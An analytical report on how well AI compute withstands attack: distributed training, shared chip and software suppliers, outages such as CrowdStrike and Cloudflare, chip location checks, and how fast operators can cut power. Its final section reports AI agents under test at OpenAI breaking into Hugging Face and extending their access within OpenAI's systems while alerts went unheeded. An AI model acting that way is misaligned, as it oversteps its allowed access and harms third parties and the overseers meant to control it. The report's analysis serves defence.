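Sites need less bandwidth if they exchange updates less often. A model of 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, each site needs a connection of 160 gigabits a second. Exchanging updates every 500 steps allows 5,000 seconds for the same transfer, so each site needs only 0.32 gigabits a second, which is slower than many home connections.

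This calculation simplifies in several ways, some of which make the task look easier than it is:

- **Waiting time.** The lower figure assumes that sites keep training while they send. If they stop to exchange updates over a connection of 0.32 gigabits a second, they will be idle for half the time. To keep each pause to 250 seconds, they need 6.4 gigabits a second.
- **The number of sites.** Two sites can simply swap their updates. With more sites, a common way of averaging requires each to send and receive almost twice the size of the model.
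- **Compression.** Sites can round the updates to fewer digits or send only the largest changes, which can cut the traffic several times over.
- **Learning.** Copies that train separately drift apart, and their average may be worse than a model trained in the ordinary way with the same number of calculations. More sites and longer rounds generally make this worse.
- **Uneven hardware.** Sites with slower chips hold up the others unless the developer gives them less work or lets them report late.

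### What developers have shown

In the original experiments, eight groups of machines trained models about as good as those from ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 400 million parameters. More usefully for a defender, the method kept working when machines dropped out or joined during training.

Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters (*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). The machines spent 83% of their time computing when they were spread across three continents, and 96% when they were all in the United States. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes one of the largest public runs of this kind, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Participants computed for about 20 minutes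 at a time and then exchanged updates for a little over a minute, so communication took up about 6% of their time.

These losses are small, but they come from small training runs. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, the *Covenant-72B* run took about 5 × 10^23 calculations, about 1/200 as many as a recent leading model. The percentages also count only the time machines spent waiting, not any extra training needed because the copies had drifted apart.

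Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) is closer to what a developer under attack would need. It trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of two to five gigabits per second, without making the sites wait for one another. When the researchers disabled whole groups of machines, the others kept training, and the missing groups rejoined later.

Large developers with their own fast networks have less need for such methods. According to Google's report on its first *Gemini* models (2023), it trained the largest of them across several data centres, over a network fast enough for ordinary training with an exchange at every step. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had trained the model in several data centres at once. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it was connecting its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin with dedicated fibre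 so that they could work on the same job. One modern pair of fibres can carry more than a hundred times the 160 gigabits a second in the example.

Using several sites gives a developer more compute, but it does not necessarily make training harder to stop. Losing any site or connection still halts ordinary training, whereas DiLoCo-type training can carry on. Suppose a run uses four sites, and each has a 90% chance of getting through a month without being disabled by an attack. Ordinary training then has a 66% chance of avoiding an interruption, while DiLoCo-type training has a 95% chance of keeping at least three sites and therefore at least three quarters of its speed.

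Large developers have so far mostly described multi-site training as a way to get more power than one location can supply. They have not shown publicly that they could move a leading training run onto scattered, damaged or borrowed machines in a crisis. The small experiments suggest that this is possible, though a developer would probably have to prepare its software in advance.

### Work that spreads more easily

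Inference is the easiest work to spread, because user requests are independent and each site needs only enough accelerators to hold the model. But inference capacity also depends on how new the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many model calls, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, partly because newer hardware suits this work better. The largest sites tend to have the newest chips, so inference capacity may be more concentrated than compute measured in H100-equivalents.

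Reinforcement learning falls between inference and ordinary training. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely. The attempts often take most of the computing, and because they are inference, they can run anywhere. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in *INTELLECT-2* (2025). Contributors around the world generated the attempts, and a central group of machines adjusted the parameters.

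The traffic is modest. Sending a new copy of the 200-gigabyte model to a distant site every hour takes about 0.44 gigabits a second, and the attempts sent back are mostly text. Training usually still works if the copies at distant sites are slightly out of date.

The machines that adjust the parameters are still a single point of failure, because an attack that disabled them would halt learning even if every other site survived. But they may be only a small part of the total, so the developer could replace them with some of the machines that had been generating attempts, if a recent copy of the model was safe.

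### Will large data centres become unnecessary?

*Against racing to AGI* predicts that large data centres will eventually become unnecessary for advancing AI. This is plausible for any fixed level of capability. Training a recent leading model takes about 10^26 calculations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, as in the earlier example of a container of chips, 50,000 of them could do this in 58 days. That many chips would have about a thirtieth of the compute at Colossus 2. In June 2026, 31 of the 35 American sites in Epoch AI's table had at least that much compute, so an attacker who missed any one of them might leave enough to repeat the run. Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed, and distributed training would let several smaller sites share the work.

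It is much less convincing as a forecast about the most advanced AI. Developers have so far used better algorithms and hardware to attempt more, rather than to make do with smaller data centres. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and companies are building single sites of over two gigawatts for 2028. Distributed training allows a project's chips to be in different places, usually with some loss of efficiency, but it does not reduce the number of chips needed.

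Many of a developer's experiments are small and independent, so researchers can spread them over surviving sites more easily than they could spread one large run. Other experiments test whether a method still works at the largest scale, which requires large clusters or fast links between clusters.

Limited electricity may lead developers to spread out their computing before the fear of attack does. A company that cannot get another gigawatt in one place has a commercial reason to build elsewhere and connect the sites. If it builds a few more gigawatt sites, an attacker has only a few more targets to hit. Spreading training over hundreds of small sites would protect it much better, but the company would need extra construction and more staff in peacetime, and its research would slow down while competitors that stayed concentrated moved ahead.

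## How much different operators' hardware and software have in common

Whether one fault could disable many operators at once depends on which hardware and software they share and how quickly a fault in a shared component can spread to all its users.

### Shares of compute by chip family

Nvidia's chips supplied more than 60% of the world's AI compute around the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google's and Amazon's own chips supplied most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts TPUs at around three quarters of Google's compute. Google has 25% of the world's compute, so TPUs make up about 19% of the world total. Chinese customers own just over 5%. Huawei's share must be smaller than that, because Epoch AI assigns every Huawei Ascend chip to Chinese customers, who also get some of their compute from Nvidia.

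| Chip family | Approximate share of AI compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | More than 60% |
| Google TPU | 19% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia, AMD Instinct, Huawei Ascend and others, together | Up to 20% |
| Huawei Ascend alone | At most about 5% |

Most of the underlying estimates have 90% confidence intervals that span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which publishes the most, and least confident about Amazon. The figures leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

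If an attacker had used a fault to disable every Nvidia chip in the world, up to 6.4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running would have kept working, slightly more than the five leading developers were using in total. A fault in one chip family therefore could not end AI development, though it could ruin a particular developer. The big cloud companies other than Google rely mainly on Nvidia, so OpenAI would probably lose most of its machines, while Google DeepMind would lose few.

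A developer could protect itself by learning to use more than one chip family. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* names two models trained on two kinds of chip: Amazon's Nova Pro, on Trainium and Nvidia chips, and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, on Huawei and Nvidia chips. Learning to use a second family is easier before an attack than after one, because engineers have to adapt and test the training software for each family.

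Even Nvidia's own chips differ between generations, and an intruder would run into those differences as Nvidia's developers have. Nvidia built software that estimates a chip's location for the security functions of its Blackwell generation, and was still exploring how to support the older Hopper and Ampere chips, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

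### Shared suppliers, from the chip to the power supply

Operators that buy different chips may still depend on the same factory, the same management software or the same maker of transformers.

| Layer | What many operators share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Google and Amazon also use their own designs, and Chinese operators use Huawei's |
| Fabrication | TSMC, which makes the chips of nearly all American designers | Huawei relies mainly on China's SMIC |
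| Memory | Three companies, which make nearly all the fast memory packaged with accelerators | Few alternatives, except in China |
| Server-management firmware, which lets staff start and monitor a machine remotely | A few suppliers, whose code runs in many brands of server | The largest operators design many of their own servers and write or adapt this code |
| Operating system | Linux, almost everywhere | Versions, settings and the timing of updates |
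| Scheduling software, which assigns jobs to machines | A few open-source programs, especially at smaller operators | The largest cloud companies run their own |
| Identity systems, which decide who may log in | Commercial suppliers that serve many smaller companies | Each large cloud company has its own, often for its whole fleet |
| Update channels | Chip makers, which issue the drivers and firmware for their own chips | Operators decide when to install an update and how many machines get it first |
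| Power equipment | A small number of makers of large transformers, switchgear and generators | Models, control systems and local grids |

Manufacturing is the most concentrated layer. TSMC makes nearly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to International Business Times Australia, and its customers include Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies that design their own chips. But chip factories, memory and power equipment mainly limit how quickly operators can replace hardware.

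A fault in software or firmware can stop machines at once. For an attacker to use it against several operators that share a supplier, each must be running an affected version that the attacker can reach. Two companies may both run Linux but use different versions, keep them behind different defences and install updates weeks apart. By contrast, one company's identity system or central control software may reach all its sites within minutes. Among the largest operators, sites run by the same company therefore have more in common than sites run by different companies. Smaller operators probably have more in common with each other than the largest do, because they buy more of their software ready-made.

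### The argument over software monocultures

Computer security researchers have argued about the dangers of shared software for more than two decades. *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003), by Dan Geer and six co-authors, set out the classic case when Windows ran on nearly all personal computers and worms were spreading through it around the world. A worm that exploits a flaw in one machine can use the same flaw in the next until it reaches a different kind of machine, so it faces few obstacles when nearly all machines are the same. The paper compared this to a farm that plants a single crop and can lose everything to one disease. It called for governments to encourage variety and suggested that no operating system should run more than half the machines in any critical infrastructure.

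Their publisher was a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors. Geer's employer, which had Microsoft as a client, let him go almost immediately.

A second system brings a second set of flaws. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given system. A company that runs one system everywhere has a 30% chance of losing everything. If it splits its machines evenly between two unrelated systems, the chance of losing everything falls to 9%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 51%. Variety is therefore good protection against an attacker who needs to compromise every machine, but it can make matters worse if the attacker only wants to cause some damage, or to get into a network anywhere and steal something.

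Ken Birman and Fred Schneider also objected, in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), that a company managing several systems is likely to make more mistakes in their settings, which many intrusions exploit. They recommended using one well-understood system and automatically varying each copy, for example by arranging its memory differently, so that an attack on a programming error that works on one copy tends to fail on another. This protects against attacks on some programming errors, but not against an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password or taken over the update channel.

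The major cloud companies can afford experts in their own systems, so the differences between the companies' systems probably don't weaken security much. But a small operator that ran three kinds of accelerator under three sets of management software might well be easier to break into than one that ran a single kind well.

### Independent programs that fail together

The coverage formula assumed that different groups of compute fail independently unless a common cause affects them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result, because they expected the teams to make different mistakes.

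Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each student worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 130 inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

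Some problems are simply harder than others, and people who have never met tend to go wrong in the same places. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had put this into a formula in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Some inputs have a higher θ than others, and the chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is:

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

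The first term is how often both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much θ differs between inputs, and it can't be negative, so joint failures are at least that common. For example, suppose programs fail only on the hardest 1% of inputs, with a 10% chance of failing on each of those. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but here they both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

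Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the formula in 1989 to programs that use different methods. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Deliberately different designs can therefore protect better than separate teams alone. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs have different designs as well as different makers, so they may fail together less often than the 27 programs written for one exercise. But rival designs can still share a weakness. In 2018, researchers disclosed that processors from several competing makers were vulnerable to the same kind of attack because they all used the same technique to run faster.

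Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs on a million random inputs, and no input made more than eight of them fail. An attacker would instead search for inputs that make eight fail at once. The differences between the programs reduced the damage much less than they would have if the programs had failed independently, but they still prevented a total failure.

### What single faults disabled in 2024 and 2025

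Four accidents give a better idea of how far one cause can spread through working computer systems.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that made Windows machines crash. The update contained data for recognising malicious programs, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million. The other 99% of Windows machines kept running, as did CrowdStrike customers' Macs and Linux machines. The damage was still severe, because the customers included airlines, hospitals and government agencies. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many by hand.

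The CrowdStrike outage is the clearest case of a single fault affecting many separate companies. Thousands of organisations with different owners, staff and buildings had computers fail on the same morning, because one supplier could change the software on all their machines at once.

Amazon's cloud failure of 19 and 20 October 2025 stayed largely within one region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* explains that a database service lost its entry in the system that tells computers where to find it. Amazon ran three copies of the program that maintained these entries, in three separate zones, so that losing one would not matter. But one slow copy overwrote a new entry with an old one, and another copy then deleted the old one as out of date. Running three copies of the same program protects against a broken machine but not against a mistake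 in the program, and here the copies caused the failure by interfering with each other.

Engineers restored the missing entry in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 because other systems had fallen behind in the meantime and failed under the backlog. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but customers could not reliably start new ones. A training run could in principle have continued if it did not need the failed services or a replacement machine. Customers could reach copies of their data in other regions, although some users in those regions had trouble logging in because part of the identity system depended on Virginia. AWS afterwards turned off the same automation worldwide, so other regions had presumably been running the same faulty program without triggering the fault.

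Microsoft's outage on 29 October 2025 was global from the start. The Stack reports that the company's status page showed a critical problem in every region. A faulty configuration change had spread through Azure Front Door, the network that carries requests from users to Microsoft's services and its customers' websites. According to InfoQ (2025), the outage lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of websites. But the fault lay between users and the servers, as Uptime Institute's *What the Azure outage revealed about internet fragility* (2025) explains, and did not destroy the servers' work. Hollywood Life (2025) reports that Microsoft suggested customers send their traffic straight to their own servers instead.

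Three weeks later, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large part of the web, had its worst outage since 2019. A file that helps its machines recognise automated visitors doubled in size after a change to a database. Cloudflare's systems copied the file to every machine in the network, where it exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that handles traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Customers' own servers kept working behind the failed network, as did Cloudflare's email processing.

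Some of Cloudflare's customers were still using an older version of the traffic software. It did not crash, but it scored every visitor as a likely robot, so websites that blocked robots turned away real people. Running two versions limited the crashes but caused a second problem that was harder to see. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on unrelated infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time.

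Three of these four faults spread through data or settings rather than new programs. Companies send such files out quickly to keep up with threats. Cloudflare refreshes its file every few minutes because malicious bots change their behaviour, and security companies need to update their software for new malware as soon as possible. This speed also spreads a mistake to every machine before anyone notices it. Operators can limit this by sending each change to a few machines first and waiting before sending it to the rest, but that delays protection against new threats. After its outage, Microsoft blocked configuration changes for a week while it added safeguards, and it now aims to restore the last working settings in about ten minutes.

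These were accidents, so the engineers could generally fix the cause by restoring an earlier file. An attacker would try to make recovery difficult, perhaps by disabling the recovery tools or damaging data. The attacker would first have to gain control of a channel that the company's own staff used legitimately. Attackers did this in 2017, when they spread the NotPetya malware through the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program. The three cloud failures did not spread to competitors' clouds, but that is weak evidence that a campaign planned to hit several clouds at once would fail.

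### Location checks and remote shut-off

American legislators want exported AI chips to share a new feature, a way of verifying their location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China and other restricted destinations. As introduced, the bill would require exporters to add this feature and to report credible signs of diversion or tampering. The government would also study further measures within a year, including ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works, and would have to consider whether each created new vulnerabilities.

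In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet become law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

The leading method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. A reply that arrives within one millisecond must have come from a chip no more than about 100 kilometres away. This method checks the chip's location but does not let anyone switch the chip off.

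Nvidia objects mainly to remote shut-off. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could use it. The company cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes a similar objection to location checks, arguing that they would add vulnerabilities to the systems that use the chips.

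Supporters answer that a location check can be ordinary software that the chip's owner controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause, absent from the bill as introduced, saying that the act does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. The quoted words do not forbid such mechanisms, although the Fund calls the clause a ban. Nvidia has meanwhile moved towards the supporters' position on tracking. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia will require some specialised cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies which chips they have and where. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

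Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, plans a stricter bill that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. Foster also says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the location requirement, but they put nothing in writing and the company has not confirmed this.

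Nvidia's argument about shut-off is sound, although the company has a commercial interest in avoiding regulation. If chips stopped working without a valid licence, an attacker who could cancel licences or block their renewal might disable many operators that otherwise had little in common. The danger would be smaller if, for instance, licences lasted for months and separate authorities issued them to different operators. A chip that kept working when it could not reach the licensing system would be safer from sabotage, but a smuggler could then evade the control by disconnecting the chip.

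Location checks are much less dangerous in this respect, since a chip that fails one need not stop working. Their main risk is the records they produce. The original bill would let the government keep a list of where each exported chip is and who uses it. A rival that stole the list would learn the locations of many sites outside the United States that it might otherwise struggle to find.

### Whether AI makes variety cheaper to overcome

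Using different platforms provides protection partly because attackers have to study each one. Suppose a team needs 12 months to prepare an attack on the first platform and eight months to adapt it to each further one. Preparing attacks on ten platforms then takes 84 months of work. If AI tools cut each adaptation to one month, the total falls to 21. A rich state might be able to do either, but more attackers could manage 21 months of work, and the targets would have less time to change their equipment.

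The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. The Institute also tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a supplier, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The attacks were simulated, and nobody had asked either model to attack those targets.

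A more than fourfold rise between two models is a good reason to expect the skilled labour behind an attack to get cheaper. But neither result measures how hard it is to move an attack from one accelerator family or cloud company to another, and a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one with alert defenders. An attacker also needs things AI cannot simply supply, such as access to isolated networks and to test equipment that few outsiders own. Each additional operator may also discover the attempt, however little labour the preparation takes, so AI would have to make intrusions harder to detect, not just easier to prepare.

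Defenders can use the same AI models, with the advantages of having their own source code, records of normal activity and permission to test their systems openly. When a chip maker uses AI to find a flaw, it can write one fix for all its customers, so a shared platform helps defenders in this respect. Large operators and chip makers can pay for this work, but small operators may depend on their suppliers.

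After finding a flaw, a defender must still write a patch, check that it does not break anything and install it on every machine. Installing firmware may interrupt a training run that occupies a whole cluster, which gives the operator a reason to wait. Once the patch is public, an attacker can use AI to work out what it fixed and attack operators that have not yet installed it. Operators that install every patch immediately are exposed for less time, but a faulty or malicious update would also reach all their machines sooner.

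## Whether defenders can stop an attack by cutting power

An operator that has not yet installed a patch can still disconnect its machines or switch them off while an intrusion is spreading. This could save most of a fleet, but some machines will fail before anyone reacts, so operators still need to keep intruders out. It works only if people notice the attack, agree to act and disconnect the machines before the attack reaches them all.

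### From the first alert to the restart

A response goes through five stages, and different people control them:

| Stage | What happens | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring software or a member of staff notices something unusual | The operator's security team, or sometimes a customer, a supplier or another victim |
| Decision | Someone decides to interrupt work that customers are paying for | On-call staff if they have the authority, otherwise executives |
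| Network isolation | Engineers cut the links between halls, between sites and to the outside world | The operator; telecoms companies can cut only the outside links |
| Power-off | Staff shut the machines down | The operator; the grid company controls only the grid supply |
| Restoration | Staff remove the malicious code and restart from clean copies | The operator, its suppliers and outside specialists |

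Staff would normally isolate the network first. This stops the intruder from sending new commands or moving to other machines. The machines stay on, which preserves the contents of their memory that investigators may need. But malicious code already on a machine can keep erasing files until staff cut the power. The code may remain in storage and could run again when the machine restarts, so staff have to clean or replace the software before they reconnect anything.

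If staff still control the management software, they can cut much of the power remotely. If the intruder has taken over the software, staff may have to walk to the cabinets and disconnect them by hand, which could take hours at a site with thousands of cabinets and a small night shift.

### Why cutting the grid supply is not enough

Engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid fails, which also makes them hard for an outsider to switch off. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, learned this when many data centres left the grid at once. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the usual arrangement. If the grid voltage drops, batteries instantly take over and power the machines until a generator starts. Some sites use large battery units of two to five megawatts,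 while others put a small one in each cabinet. A third design uses a spinning flywheel to supply power until a diesel engine starts.

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts left the grid because their own control systems switched them to backup power, as the owners intended. No utility disconnected them. Many of these systems count disturbances, and after three within a minute they keep the site off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

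If a grid company cut the supply to a data centre under attack, the site's generators would probably start. The company would have to keep the supply off until the fuel ran out, which could take a day or more, and the operator could have more diesel delivered. A site with its own power plant might be unaffected. To stop the machines quickly, someone has to disconnect them on the operator's side of the batteries and generators. The operator has to do this willingly, or the state has to compel it.

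### Who can order a shutdown

An operator can switch off its own machines without anyone's permission, although its customers may claim compensation. A developer that rents compute can stop its own work but usually cannot cut power to the building. A cloud company's headquarters can shut down all its sites, including those abroad, while a government can compel only people and companies on its own territory.

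Some governments have legal powers that might apply, though legislators mostly wrote them for other emergencies:

- In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. This might support an order to cut a data centre's outside links. It is much less clear that it would support an order to switch off the computers.
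- In Texas, Senate Bill 6 (2025) requires new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more to let utilities cut their supply when the grid runs short. The law is meant to protect the grid, and in some emergencies a data centre can comply by starting its own generators.
- In the European Union, the NIS2 Directive (2022) lets national authorities give large data centre and cloud companies binding instructions on how to prevent or remedy a security incident. This is the closest fit of the four.
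- In China, the Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in particular areas during a major security incident, with approval from the central government.

Officials are unlikely to be able to use any of these powers within minutes, because they would have to learn of the attack, decide which law applied and reach someone at the site who could carry out the order. They might do better to agree with operators in advance on which alarms justify a shutdown and who may order one. An order could then help against an attack that spread over several hours or moved from operator to operator.

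### How much a fast response saves

Suppose an operator has 100 data halls, and an attack disables two of them every minute. Monitoring software raises the alarm after five minutes, managers take seven minutes to decide, and engineers need three to disconnect everything. By then 15 minutes have passed. The operator has lost 30 halls and saved 70. In general, until there is nothing left to disable:

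halls lost = halls disabled per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to disconnect)

A minute saved at any stage saves two halls. After 50 minutes, all the halls are gone and a shutdown is pointless.

Many attacks speed up as they spread, because each infected machine can infect others. Compare the steady attack with one that starts in a single hall and doubles every three minutes:

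| Minutes before cut-off | Halls lost to the steady attack | Halls lost to the doubling attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 12 | 24 | 16 |
| 15 | 30 | 32 |
| 18 | 36 | 64 |
| 20 | 40 | All 100 |

The two attacks do about the same damage in the first 15 minutes. If managers hesitate for another five minutes, the first attack takes ten more halls, while the second takes all the remaining halls.

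An operator can also limit the damage in advance by dividing its network. If the 100 halls form ten separate blocks of ten and the intruder can get into only one block, the operator loses at most ten halls, however slowly it responds.

A patient attacker can plant code in every hall beforehand and trigger it everywhere at once. All 100 halls then fail in the first minute, so the 15-minute response saves none of them. If the code is set to act at a particular time, cutting the network even a few seconds before the attack would not help. Shared update channels make this more worrying. The defenders' best chance is to find the code before it runs.

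### NotPetya and Saudi Aramco

Two attacks on large companies give real times to compare with the example. Neither was on AI compute, and most of the machines were office computers, but both companies tried to stop the spread by disconnecting.

NotPetya, the malware that spread through the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program in June 2017, reached the Danish shipping company Maersk through a computer in Odesa. Within minutes it was crippling offices and ports around the world, according to the Columbia University case study *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). Staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network. By then most of the damage was probably done, since Maersk had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its IT staff had earlier planned and budgeted for a more secure network, but the company never built it, partly because the improvement did not count towards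 IT executives' pay.

Maersk lost about 150 servers that controlled who could log in to its systems. Staff could restore any of these servers from the others, but not if all of them failed together. After calling hundreds of offices, the recovery team found one intact copy in Ghana, where a power failure had happened to disconnect the office from the network during the attack. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so an employee took it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew to Britain with it.

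The power failure in Ghana saved the server because it happened before the malware arrived. Maersk could have gained the same protection deliberately by keeping one copy offline. AI developers could keep offline copies of their checkpoints and of the systems they would need to restart their clusters.

Rebuilding Maersk's network took ten days, with up to 600 people working at the recovery centre at once, and full recovery took nearly two months. According to CIO Dive, Maersk's chairman said that rebuilding so much infrastructure would normally take at least six months, and that volume fell by 20% in the meantime. Deloitte, a consultancy Maersk hired to help, says it worked to prevent reinfection and checked more than 1,200 new servers. An AI operator would face the same task after an emergency shutdown, because even machines that seemed healthy might contain malicious code.

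On 15 August 2012, malware called Shamoon started erasing files at the oil company Saudi Aramco while most employees were away for Ramadan. According to CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), technicians pulled cables out of servers at data centres around the world and unplugged every office from the internet, but the malware still wiped or damaged 35,000 computers within hours. CNNMoney's account comes from Chris Kubecka, a consultant Aramco hired after the attack, and Aramco did not respond to a request to confirm the details. In 2012 the company put the number at 30,000 workstations. *Saudi Aramco Back on Track after Malware Attack* (Jelea, 2012) quotes Aramco's statement that it had isolated all its systems from outside access as a precaution.

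It is hard to tell how many computers the technicians saved, since an attack also stops spreading when it runs out of machines to infect. Kubecka says the attack began when an employee clicked a link in a scam email, while CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, from a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, attributes it to an insider. Cutting off the internet would do little against an insider, and Shamoon could spread between machines inside the company's network, so the technicians had to cut internal links too.

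Aramco kept pumping 9.5 million barrels of oil a day because drilling and pumping ran on automated systems that the company had already isolated. The rest of the business went back to typewriters and fax machines. The Register (2012) reported that Aramco restored its main internal network services after ten days, but Kubecka says it took five months to bring a newly secured system online. The two figures probably describe different stages of recovery.

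In both cases, separation that existed before the attack saved more than emergency disconnection is known to have saved. Large AI operators may be able to react faster than Maersk or Aramco, since they manage their machines centrally and have staff on duty at all hours. But nobody has had to disconnect a whole AI fleet during an attack, and central management could also help an intruder move through the fleet.

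### What the next operator gains

Operators can respond faster if the first one attacked warns the others. Suppose ten operators have 100 halls each, and each loses two halls a minute from the start of an attack until it responds. If each takes 15 minutes to respond, together they lose 30% of their halls. If the attacker instead moves from one operator to the next, and a warning lets the other nine respond in five minutes, those nine lose ten halls each and the total loss falls to 12%. An operator that disconnects before the attack reaches it loses only the work it would have done while disconnected.

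Past warnings have not worked this well. Less than two weeks after the attack on Aramco, suspected state-sponsored attackers knocked the Qatari gas company RasGas offline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas*. NotPetya also came after a very public warning. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware caused about $4 billion in losses using a tool that NotPetya would also use. Microsoft had already released a fix for newer versions of Windows, but millions of computers still lacked it a month later. Steinberg and colleagues add that NotPetya could also spread to machines that had the fix, so owners who had installed it were still in danger.

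Warnings also take time to arrive. Under the NIS2 Directive, a company has up to 24 hours after discovering a serious incident to send the authorities an early warning. Operators could warn each other directly, but a company under attack may be unsure what is happening and reluctant to tell its competitors or customers.

### Switching off the machines behind an attack

Defenders can also shut down the machines an attack is coming from. This is easiest if those machines belong to a company that wants the attack to stop. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it did not know what they were doing.

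| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
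| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and blocks the test from running |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that all work using the main model's family has stopped |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model that it had missed |

Most of these times come from OpenAI's technical report. The first shutdowns came five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, and during that time the agents extended their access within OpenAI's systems. But the company had already lost 22 days since the alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. Staff had found the right test run in OpenAI's systems on 27 June, but they had less reason to stop it because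 the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

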